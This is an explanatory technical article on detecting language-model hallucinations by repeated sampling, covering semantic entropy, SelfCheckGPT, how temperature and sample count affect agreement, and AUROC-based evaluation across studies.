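# Temperature, decoding settings and sample count in hallucination detection by repeated sampling

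## How repeated sampling is used to detect hallucinations

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact, such as an invented court case or a wrong date. Checking each answer against a trusted source would catch it, but often no such source is available. In detection by repeated sampling, a program instead asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers agree. Disagreement suggests that the model is guessing, while agreement is some evidence that it is not, though a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. The measurement depends on how the program samples the answers and how many it samples.

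### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

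$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) explains that decoding rules differ in how much randomness they use. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several of the most probable partial answers in parallel. Multinomial sampling, which most detection methods use, draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Two adjustments are common. Temperature (T) divides the token scores before they become probabilities, so higher values spread probability over more tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

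*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which introduced one of the two best-known detection methods, uses two unfinished sentences to explain why the spread of answers is informative. After "Lionel Messi is a", the token "footballer" has a high probability, so repeated samples will mostly agree. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, and one sample may produce "carpenter" and the next "lawyer". Because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the sentence then follows from whichever profession was sampled.

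Resampling can therefore expose only arbitrary errors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call these errors confabulations, meaning wrong claims that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect) under identical instructions. They say the method does not cover misconceptions learned from bad training data, which the model repeats in each sample.

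### The procedure

The methods differ in detail but share five steps.

1. Generate the judged answer, the one whose truth is in question. The usual choice is a low temperature, which brings it close to the model's most probable answer.
2. Draw N resamples: further answers to the same prompt, normally at a higher temperature, with only the random seed changing.
3. Compare the answers by meaning.
4. Turn the comparisons into a single score.
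5. Flag the answer if the score passes a threshold. The system can then withhold it, attach a warning or look the matter up.

Comparing meanings is the difficult part, because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can be the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treated two answers as equivalent when each entailed the other in the context of the question, as judged by a small language model built to recognise entailment. Against 300 hand-labelled answers, that classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, whose questions come with a supporting passage. Other methods convert each answer into a vector and call two answers equivalent if their vectors are similar enough. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) did this with a similarity cut-off between 0.80 and 0.95, chosen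 separately for each dataset.

Either technique can make errors that look like uncertainty in the model. Farquhar and colleagues report that, for a question about the launch of a television service, some resamples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The comparison put these in separate groups, so the score was high even though the answers did not conflict.

Long answers have to be checked in parts, since a biography can be right about a birthplace and wrong about a career. Manakul and colleagues score each sentence of the judged passage separately against the resampled passages. Farquhar and colleagues found that regenerated sentences were often about a different topic, so they split the passage into factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim could answer, then drew three new answers to each question.

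### One question, ten resamples

Suppose a model is asked "In what year did the Tay Bridge collapse?" and the answer being judged is "1878". That is wrong, because the bridge, in Scotland, opened in 1878 and fell in 1879. The ten resamples below are invented for illustration.

| Year given | Resamples | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1878 | "1878." / "In 1878." / "It was 1878." / "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1878." / "The bridge fell in 1878." | 5 |
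| 1879 | "1879." / "It collapsed in 1879." / "The collapse happened in 1879." | 3 |
| 1877 | "It fell in 1877." | 1 |
| 1880 | "The year was 1880." | 1 |

Each row is a semantic cluster, a group of resamples that mean the same thing. Five of the ten resamples support the judged answer, so the agreement rate is 0.5. Some methods compare the resamples only with each other and define the agreement rate as the share of pairs that match, which here is 13 of 45, or 0.29. Because the two methods give different rates for the same ten answers, a reported agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

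**Agreement with the judged answer.** SelfCheckGPT belongs to this family. In its best-performing version a language model reads each resample and answers whether it supports sentence $i$ of the judged passage. A yes counts 0, a no counts 1, anything else 0.5, and the score is the average over the N resamples:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

A version that needs less compute replaces the yes or no with an entailment model's probability that the resample contradicts the sentence. On 238 GPT-3 passages about people and other Wikipedia subjects, passage-level scores correlated with human ratings of factuality at 0.78 for the yes-or-no version and 0.74 for the entailment version. A version that measured only textual similarity reached 0.58 with the same resamples, so the choice of comparison matters a good deal.

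Fadeeva and colleagues state the same idea in general form as the dissimilarity score. It is the expected difference in meaning between the judged answer $y_*$ and an answer drawn from the model, and in practice an average over resamples:

$$U_D(y_* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[1 - s(y, y_*)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(1 - s(y^{(n)}, y_*)\right)$$

Here $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. If $s$ is always 0 or 1, dissimilarity is one minus the agreement rate, which gives 0.5 in the Tay Bridge example.

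**Semantic entropy.** Kuhn and colleagues introduced this score, which measures how widely the answers spread over clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(C_k)\,\log p(C_k)$$

The simplest estimate of $p(C_k)$ is the share of resamples in the cluster. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting entropy discrete semantic entropy; statisticians would call it a plug-in estimate. The Tay Bridge shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 1.17 with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten resamples fell into one cluster and 2.30 if all ten disagreed. Entropy over exact wordings would also be 2.30 here because no two strings match, so clustering is needed to avoid treating rewordings as different answers.

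Where the model's token probabilities are available, a program can add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster instead of counting them. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate with three answers to a question about the capital of France, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are Paris, Rome and London, the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and London, the first two merge and it drops to 0.33. Counting needs only the text of the answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. (Their probability-based formula is not quite the one from 2023. The earlier version averaged the log-probabilities of the clusters without weighting them, so figures under the same name in the two papers are not strictly comparable.)

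The families can give different results when the judged answer is unusual. If the model's judged answer had been 1880, its agreement rate would have been 0.1, but the semantic entropy would still have been 1.17, because entropy is calculated from all the sampled answers to the question and doesn't depend on which answer is being judged.

### Measuring how well a score works

To test a detector, researchers take questions with known answers, label each judged answer right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones got higher uncertainty scores. They usually summarize the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

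Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three wrong answers have semantic entropies of 1.17, 0.80 and 0, and its two right answers have 0.33 and 0. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has higher entropy in four pairs and lower entropy in one. The sixth pair is a tie at zero, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, using models from 2023. It averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. With GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues measured between 0.48 and 0.62 for standard semantic entropy on seven datasets, and on four of them it did about as well as chance.

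AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can't be used to choose one. For that reason, Pawar and colleagues also report how many hallucinations each method catches when false alarms are limited to between 1% and 15% of the good answers.

The other common measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, used for translation and speech recognition. Imagine discarding answers one after another, the most uncertain first, and plotting the average quality of what remains. An oracle that discarded the worst answers first would give the best possible curve, and discarding at random gives a flat one. PRR compares the areas above the random line:

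$$PRR = \frac{\text{area between the detector's curve and the random line}}{\text{area between the oracle's curve and the random line}}$$

A PRR of 1 is optimal, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means right answers tended to get higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones. PRR can also be computed from graded quality scores, such as ratings of summaries, whereas AUROC requires each answer to be labeled right or wrong.

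The drawback of PRR is that authors cut the curve off at different points. They cut it off on the ground that nobody would deploy a system that rejects nearly everything. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) caps rejection at 75% of answers, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) caps it at 50%. The choice of cap can change the score a lot. In the five-question example, the two most uncertain answers are both wrong, so the detector matches the oracle up to that point and its PRR with a 50% cap is a perfect 1. The third answer rejected is correct, so a 75% cap lowers the PRR to about 0.48 if one simply adds up the gains in accuracy after each rejection.

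### The customary settings and where they come from

Most current defaults come from two papers. Manakul and colleagues generated the passage to be judged at temperature 0 with beam search, then drew 20 resamples at temperature 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1.0, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50, which limits the choice of each token to the 50 most probable. They generated the answer to be judged at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt. They chose ten samples after a supplementary analysis, but remark that the method did not seem particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. The accompanying blog post from OATML, their research group at Oxford, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calls five or so samples "plenty" and estimates that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times the computation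 of a plain answer.

One reason to sample at temperature 1.0 is that dividing the token scores by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the resamples follow the model's own distribution. The share of resamples in a cluster then estimates the probability that the model gives to that cluster's meaning, as the formulas above assume. Top-p and top-k limits, both of which Farquhar and colleagues used, make this assumption slightly inaccurate because they remove improbable tokens.

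Later work has mostly kept these numbers. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) runs SelfCheckGPT with 20 resamples because the original paper did. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts 16 detectors through the same pipeline, cites both papers for its sampling set-up but draws only five resamples. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) draw ten at temperature 1.0, as do Pawar and colleagues, who went up to 20 for reading handwritten cheques. Later work also still generates the judged answer at a lower temperature than the resamples. For example, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) pairs a "base response" at temperature 0 with resamples at high temperature.

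| Study | Resamples | Sampling settings |
|---|---|---|
| Manakul and colleagues | 20 | T = 1.0 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | T = 1.0, top-p 0.9, top-k 50 |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | T = 1.0 |
| *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* | 10 | T = 1.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | T = 1.0, top-p 0.9 |
| Pawar and colleagues | 10 (20 for cheques) | T = 1.0 |

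Some papers depart from the usual setup. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) uses three samples at temperature 0.8 with top-p at 0.95. It counts a question as hallucinated if none of the three samples contains the correct answer, rather than judging a separate answer. *HACK* (2025) keeps temperature 1 for semantic entropy but repeats the measurement at 0.5 to check that the hallucinations it classes as certain were not caused by the temperature setting. It found more of these hallucinations at 0.5.

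## How temperature changes agreement between samples

Temperature changes how often repeated samples agree, even when the model and the question stay the same. At a very low temperature, the model repeats its most likely answer and appears certain about everything, while at a very high one its answers vary so much that it appears uncertain about everything. Detection works only between these extremes, where samples agree noticeably more on questions the model can answer than on questions it can't.

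### From scores to probabilities

At each step a model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and temperature enters as a divisor:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, which amounts to greedy decoding. As T grows without limit, all tokens in the vocabulary approach equal probability.

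Dividing the scores has the same effect as raising the probabilities to a power. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability at T = 1 plus a constant shared by all tokens, and the constant cancels. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give the result as

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

Temperature changes how much more likely one token is than another, but not their order. If one token is 18 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 324 times as likely at T = 0.5 (18 squared) and about 4.2 times as likely at T = 2 (the square root of 18). *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature "can only flatten or sharpen what the base model already prefers". So if the most likely one-token answer is wrong, it remains the most likely at every temperature.

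### Two questions at four temperatures

For example, a model might answer two questions that each have three possible one-token answers, so the formula covers the whole answer. On the first question, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. On the second, the probabilities are more evenly spread, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The chance that two resamples match is the sum of the squared answer probabilities. At T = 1 that is 0.815 for the known question and 0.38 for the unknown one. At T = 0.5 the unknown question's probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 (0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 before rescaling), and the chance of a match rises to 0.50.

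| Temperature | Known: chance of a match | Unknown: chance of a match | Gap | Gap in probability of the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.380 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.345 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

At T = 0.25, sampling mostly hides the model's uncertainty about the second question. Its top answer, which has a probability of only 0.5 at T = 1, comes up 87% of the time. In about 24% of trials, all ten resamples would be identical and the semantic entropy would be zero, just as for a question the model knows. At T = 1 that would happen in about one trial in a thousand. Consistent with this, *HACK* counted more hallucinations as certain at T = 0.5 than at T = 1.

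At T = 2, the gap in agreement between the known and unknown questions is small because the model answers the known question less consistently. It gives its top answer only 68% of the time, down from 90%. Agreement on the unknown question can't fall much, because with three possible answers the chance of a match is at least one in three. Random variation makes the small gap harder to detect. With ten resamples, the measured match rate for the known question has a standard deviation of about 0.16 at T = 2, nearly as large as the gap.

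The gap in this example is widest, at 0.52, when T is about 0.65. That temperature won't suit every model, because it depends on how peaked the original probabilities were. If a more confident model gave 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 on the known question and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the unknown one, the gap would be 0.06 at T = 0.5, 0.32 at T = 1 and 0.39 at T = 1.5. A more confident model therefore needs a higher temperature to produce a clear gap between the two questions.

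The best temperature also depends on the score used. The last column of the table applies to methods that compare resamples with the answer being judged, and it assumes that this is the model's most probable answer. In that column, T = 1 separates the two questions better than T = 0.5.

Kuhn and colleagues observed the same tradeoff in real answers to trivia questions. As they raised the temperature, the sampled answers overlapped less in wording and fewer were correct. In their tests, semantic entropy worked best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5.

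### What longer answers add

Most answers have more than one token, and the decoder applies temperature to each token separately. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the resulting probability of a whole text $y$:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\prod_i Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<i})^{1/T}$$

The numerator matches the one-token formula, but the denominator doesn't, because each $Z_i$ depends on the text written so far and so differs between answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a "common misconception" that low-temperature sampling raises the probability of each whole text to a power.

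*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes two-token answers using only the tokens *a* and *b*. The first token is *a* 60% of the time, and the second is then *a* 90% of the time. If the first token is *b*, the second is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. When T = 0.5 is applied token by token, 31% of answers start with *b*. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and rescaling them would lower that to 21%, since neither answer that starts with *b* is very likely on its own. With token-by-token temperature, the first choice depends only on the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, not on what follows. It therefore leaves more weight on openings that lead to scattered answers than the one-token formula would suggest.

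Raising the temperature can make sampled texts less diverse. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the entropy of a single choice never falls as temperature rises, but they construct a two-token example in which the entropy of the whole text does fall. The two possible first tokens are almost equally likely (0.51 and 0.49). After the likelier one, the next token is nearly a 50/50 choice, and after the other it is 99% certain. At low temperatures the model picks the likelier first token more often, so it faces the 50/50 choice more often. The entropy of the text falls slightly, from 1.077 at T = 0.1 to 1.053 at T = 0.5. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether this matters for real models.

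A more practical problem is the size of the vocabulary. The two-question example had three possible answers, but a current model chooses among 100,000 tokens or more. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.9999, and the remaining 0.0001 is spread evenly over 100,000 others. At T = 1 the model almost never picks one of the others. At T = 1.5 it does so about 9% of the time, and at T = 2 about 76% of the time. Flattening raises each tiny probability only a little, but the increases add up over so many tokens. At 9% per token, only about 15% of 20-token answers would contain none of these unlikely tokens. Top-p and similar limits guard against this.

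*Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At 0.8, fewer than one in a thousand of the sampled tokens lay outside the model's 100 most probable. At 1.5, 88% lay outside the 200 most probable, and the text became incoherent. Two language models ranked the three responses to each prompt and almost always put the one from 1.5 last. The rankings of the responses from 0.3 and 0.8 were much closer. The responses were stories and lists of ideas of up to 300 tokens. A short factual answer has fewer tokens and so fewer chances to go wrong, but a biography checked sentence by sentence has many.

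A stray token also affects everything after it, because the model conditions on its own text. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) drew text at various temperatures but always measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at T = 1. On easy and medium questions, this entropy rose with the sampling temperature, and it rose much faster in responses that ended in a wrong answer. Because the entropy was always measured at T = 1, the rise came from the text already drawn, which had led the model into passages where it was less sure how to continue.

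Raising the temperature varies the wording of samples as well as their content. This lowers scores based on textual overlap even when the meaning stays the same, and makes clustering more likely to separate answers that agree.

### Which temperature expresses the model's own uncertainty

When each temperature gives a different level of agreement, researchers disagree about which level reflects the model and which results from the temperature setting.

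One argument for sampling at T = 1 is that pre-training fits a model's next-token probabilities to existing text at that temperature. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether those probabilities also give calibrated confidence in whole answers. A model is calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels. To measure confidence, they drew 50 answers per question at T = 1, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group. Nearly all the base models they tested, meaning models with pre-training only, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including ones with under a billion parameters.

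Their explanation is that pre-training removes errors that are easy to fix. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its answers showed 70% confidence, it could lower its training loss by making its most likely answer a little less likely in those cases. To do that, it must be able to predict roughly how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. They prove part of this argument and support the rest with experiments.

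The same theory implies that the argument fails when training rewards good responses instead of fitting existing text, because a model then has no such incentive. Many of the instruction-tuned models in the study were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, a version tuned only on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version further trained on preferences between responses did not. Models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, because a model can't anticipate its answer before working it out. On school-level problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but held only a weak plurality. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised calibration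 error by 13.1%. Adding the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, raised it by another 2.7%. The case for T = 1 is therefore weakest for tuned models in chat format, which nearly everyone uses and which most need checking.

**Tuning the temperature on data** can work better than using a customary value. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted a single temperature for each dataset on about 60,000 questions with known answers, using three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The fitted temperature generally gave better calibration and a higher AUROC than the customary values of 0.5 and 1.0. It also did better overall than methods that learn a separate temperature for each token. They argue that those methods waste their flexibility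 on filler words, while a single temperature has to suit the whole answer.

Mattei and Loureiro's theory offers some support for this approach. They show that, for a single choice with a clear favourite, the tempered distribution is the closest to the original, in the information-theoretic sense, of all distributions with a given entropy. Changing the temperature is therefore the least distorting way to make the model's distribution more or less spread out. The result does not carry over to token-by-token sampling of longer texts.

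**A third view** is that no single temperature is right, because each setting defines a separate model. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, write that choosing a temperature "effectively means that a different language model is used". On this view, the usual procedure takes an answer from one model, at T = 0.1, and checks it against resamples from another, at T = 1. They say that researchers understand little about how the two kinds of sampling are related. Lamb and colleagues avoided the mismatch by choosing the answer from the most probable cluster of resamples. The resulting uncertainty scores generally predicted errors better than scores paired with a separate greedy answer.

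Part of the disagreement is about whether a score should be well calibrated or rank answers well. AUROC depends only on ranking, and a well-calibrated score can rank answers badly. For example, a confidence score that always equals the model's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. If the aim is to rank answers by risk and labelled questions are available, there is little reason to require T = 1. Without labels, T = 1 at least has a justification that doesn't depend on the dataset, though a fairly weak one for chat models.

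### When reported probabilities ignore the temperature

Some scores use the model's token probabilities as well as its text, and these probabilities may not match the sampling temperature. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, point out that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and the OpenAI interface typically report probabilities calculated at T = 1, whatever temperature was used to generate the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) defines reported log-probabilities the same way. A program that samples answers at T = 0.5 can therefore receive probabilities from a different distribution than the one that produced the answers.

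For Moslonka and colleagues this is an advantage. Their detector averages the entropy of the token probabilities over a single response, and at a very low temperature that entropy would shrink towards zero if the reported figures followed the setting. Because they don't, the detector still works when a user has chosen cautious settings. (The sampling temperature still has an indirect effect, since it determines which text the model is conditioning on.)

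For semantic entropy, the mismatch can change what the score measures. Kuhn and colleagues specify that the resamples must come from the distribution whose entropy is being estimated. Sampling at T = 0.5, as they recommend, meets this requirement only if the probabilities are also calculated at T = 0.5. The table shows the result for the unknown question from the earlier example if they are calculated at T = 1 instead, assuming enough resamples to make random variation negligible.

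| How the program estimates entropy | Drawn at T = 0.5 | Drawn at T = 1 | Drawn at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the answers in each cluster | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Add the reported probability of each distinct answer | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Add the reported probability of every resample, repeats included | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Average the negative log of the reported probability over resamples | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

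Counting how often each answer appears gives the entropy at the sampling temperature, while summing over distinct answers using their model probabilities gives the entropy at T = 1, whatever the sampling temperature. With the second method, temperature affects only which answers appear in a sample of realistic size. A low temperature still hides uncertainty because the sample misses rarer answers.

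The third method counts an answer's probability twice, because a likely answer appears more often and also carries more weight each time. It corresponds to Lamb and colleagues' cluster score, which sums over all the samples in a cluster after a length adjustment that doesn't affect one-token answers. Even at T = 1 it gives 0.85, the value that plain counting gives at T = 0.5. The last method mixes the two distributions, and when T is not 1, its result is not the entropy of either one. At T = 2 it is higher than both entropies.

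The remedy is to recalculate the probabilities at the temperature used for sampling. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that divides every logit by T, applies the softmax at each token, multiplies the token probabilities along each answer, and then adds up the answers' probabilities within each cluster. This is simple for someone running the model, who has all the logits. It is harder through an API, because the softmax needs the whole vocabulary and OpenAI's API returns at most 20 tokens per step. Below T = 1, the missing tokens hardly matter. Moslonka and colleagues found that the tokens outside the top ten typically held less than 0.01% of the probability for one Mistral model, and a lower temperature shrinks that share further. Above T = 1, the missing tokens' share grows, and as the 100,000-token example showed, it can exceed that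 of the returned tokens.

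## Detection accuracy measured at different temperatures

Most researchers who compared several temperatures found that detection was less accurate at very low and very high settings. They disagree about which setting in between works best, with reported values from 0.5 to 1.5. Many of the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. In some studies, the temperature also changed the answers being judged, so the detector had different errors to find at each setting.

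### The early result in favour of 0.5

Kuhn and colleagues varied the temperature in the paper that introduced semantic entropy, and found that the method's AUROC peaked at T = 0.5 on both TriviaQA and CoQA. They used about 8,000 questions from each dataset and tested OPT, a family of open models that had only been pre-trained, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. For most experiments they drew ten resamples per question. They generated the answer to be judged separately, using a randomized form of beam search, and counted it as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer.

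They attribute this to the tradeoff between varied and correct samples noted in the previous section, and add that more accurate models usually give better uncertainty estimates.

Part of the drop in detection accuracy at high temperatures came from the step that compares meanings. At T = 1.5, many of the CoQA answers were nonsensical strings of words taken from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues manually checked 100 of the entailment classifier's decisions at this temperature and found only 61% correct, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. On CoQA, a length-adjusted entropy that needs no clustering outperformed semantic entropy at high temperatures. The optimum of 0.5 therefore depends on the classifier as well as the language model, and a more accurate classifier might have allowed a higher temperature.

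Kuhn and colleagues found the same best temperature on both datasets, so they suggested that it might hold more widely. Later work mostly used the customary 1.0 instead. For example, the system in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) withholds an answer if fewer than half of the resamples drawn at 1.0 support it. The models had also changed. OPT had no instruction tuning, and tuned models tend to be more confident, which by the reasoning of the previous section raises the best temperature.

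### A test on seven datasets

A September 2026 study by Pawar and colleagues covers more kinds of question. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini) on seven datasets, normally with ten resamples at T = 1.0, and compared 13 uncertainty scores. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers as hallucinated or not, usually by comparing them with a reference answer or source text. The last column of the table shows their results for plain semantic entropy with GPT-4.1-mini at T = 1.0, with 95% confidence intervals.

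| Dataset | Task | Questions | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance | Recalling facts about finance and law | 200 | 0.51 (0.42–0.59) |
| AmbigQA | Questions with several valid readings | 198 | 0.63 (0.54–0.72) |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require combining facts | 199 | 0.50 (0.43–0.57) |
| SQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage | 200 | 0.45 (0.41–0.50) |
| Financial Summaries | Summarizing texts full of similar names and figures | 171 | 0.50 (0.50–0.51) |
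| Long-Text QA | Five-part questions about long documents | 30 | 0.47 (0.36–0.58) |
| Cheque Generation | Reading handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.48 (0.40–0.56) |

They then repeated the experiment at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2, but did not name the model they used. The figures they quote are for their "stacked classifier", a logistic regression trained on labelled answers. Its inputs include a semantic score and the number of clusters, but also dozens of features of the token probabilities and the length of the answers. Its accuracy could therefore change with temperature even if agreement between answers remained equally informative.

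Averaged over its three versions, the classifier did best on AmbigQA at T = 0.5, with an AUROC of 0.700. At T = 1.2 it scored 0.461, slightly worse than guessing. On HotpotQA it did best at T = 1.2, scoring 0.706, compared with 0.634 at T = 0.5. Pawar and colleagues connect the HotpotQA result to the share of questions on which all resamples fell into one semantic cluster, which dropped from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. The drop gave the classifier more cases in which the semantic features could vary. This explanation fails for AmbigQA, where the single-cluster share was highest at the temperature that gave the best AUROC.

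For the other detectors, including semantic entropy, the appendix shows the effect of temperature only in a graph. Pawar and colleagues conclude from the graph that higher temperatures usually produced more clusters but did not consistently improve AUROC.

The single-cluster shares help explain why plain semantic entropy has so little room to improve. It is zero for every question with a single cluster, so those questions all tie. Suppose half of the HotpotQA answers were wrong. If 89% of questions have a single cluster, AUROC is highest when the other 11% all have wrong answers. Those would be 22% of the wrong answers and would rank above every right one, while the remaining wrong answers would tie with the right ones, giving an AUROC of 0.61. If 79% have a single cluster, the maximum is 0.71. A higher temperature raises the maximum, but the score only gets closer to it if the wrong answers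 scatter and the right ones don't.

### How large a difference has to be

With about 200 questions per dataset, an AUROC can move by several hundredths just because of which questions the researchers happened to pick. The statisticians James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual approximation for this error in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right answers, the standard error is

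$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w\,n_r}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both outscore a random right one, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random wrong answer outscores two random right ones. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.60, $Q_2$ is 0.64 and the standard error is about 0.034, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.82.

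The standard error depends mostly on the number of answers in the rarer class. If only 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, it rises to 0.065, so testing an accurate model takes many more questions than testing an inaccurate one. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error.

A comparison between two temperatures involves two such errors. If each temperature had its own set of 200 questions, the difference in AUROC would have a standard error of 0.049 and would need to reach about 0.10 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Using the same questions at both temperatures lowers this threshold, because an unusually hard question affects both results. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.7, a difference of about 0.05 is enough.

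Trying more temperatures tends to widen the gap between the best and worst results, even when the differences are due to chance. If five temperatures were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still appear to beat the worst by 0.08 on average. Testing all five on the same questions reduces this gap but does not eliminate it.

By this standard, the HotpotQA gain of 0.07 could easily be chance. The AmbigQA drop of 0.24 is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the stacked classifier's scores also vary because it is trained on a small set of answers. Pawar and colleagues provide a check on this variation, having run GPT-4.1-mini a second time with newly generated answers. On AmbigQA, the classifier averaged 0.55 in the first run and 0.46 in the second. The second figure matches the lowest in the temperature experiment, though both runs used T = 1.0.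 On HotpotQA, the average rose from 0.60 to 0.66, nearly as large a change as the one attributed to temperature. The evidence that detection works best at opposite temperatures on the two datasets is therefore weak. The 0.700 on AmbigQA at T = 0.5 is the result most likely to need an explanation.

### Other tests on short answers

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from medicine and related professions. Each model answered each question ten times with top-p at 0.9. The main experiments used T = 0.6, and a second run used T = 1.0. The higher temperature had little effect on the models' accuracy ranking or on the calibration and AUROC of semantic entropy. At T = 1.0, the AUROC ranged from 0.665 for Mistral-7B to 0.898 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model.

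DeepSeek-R1-70B was the exception to the general finding, becoming less accurate and less well calibrated at the higher temperature. It had the best AUROC of the ten models but the worst calibration error, 0.119, so its score was useful for ranking answers by risk but misleading when read as a probability.

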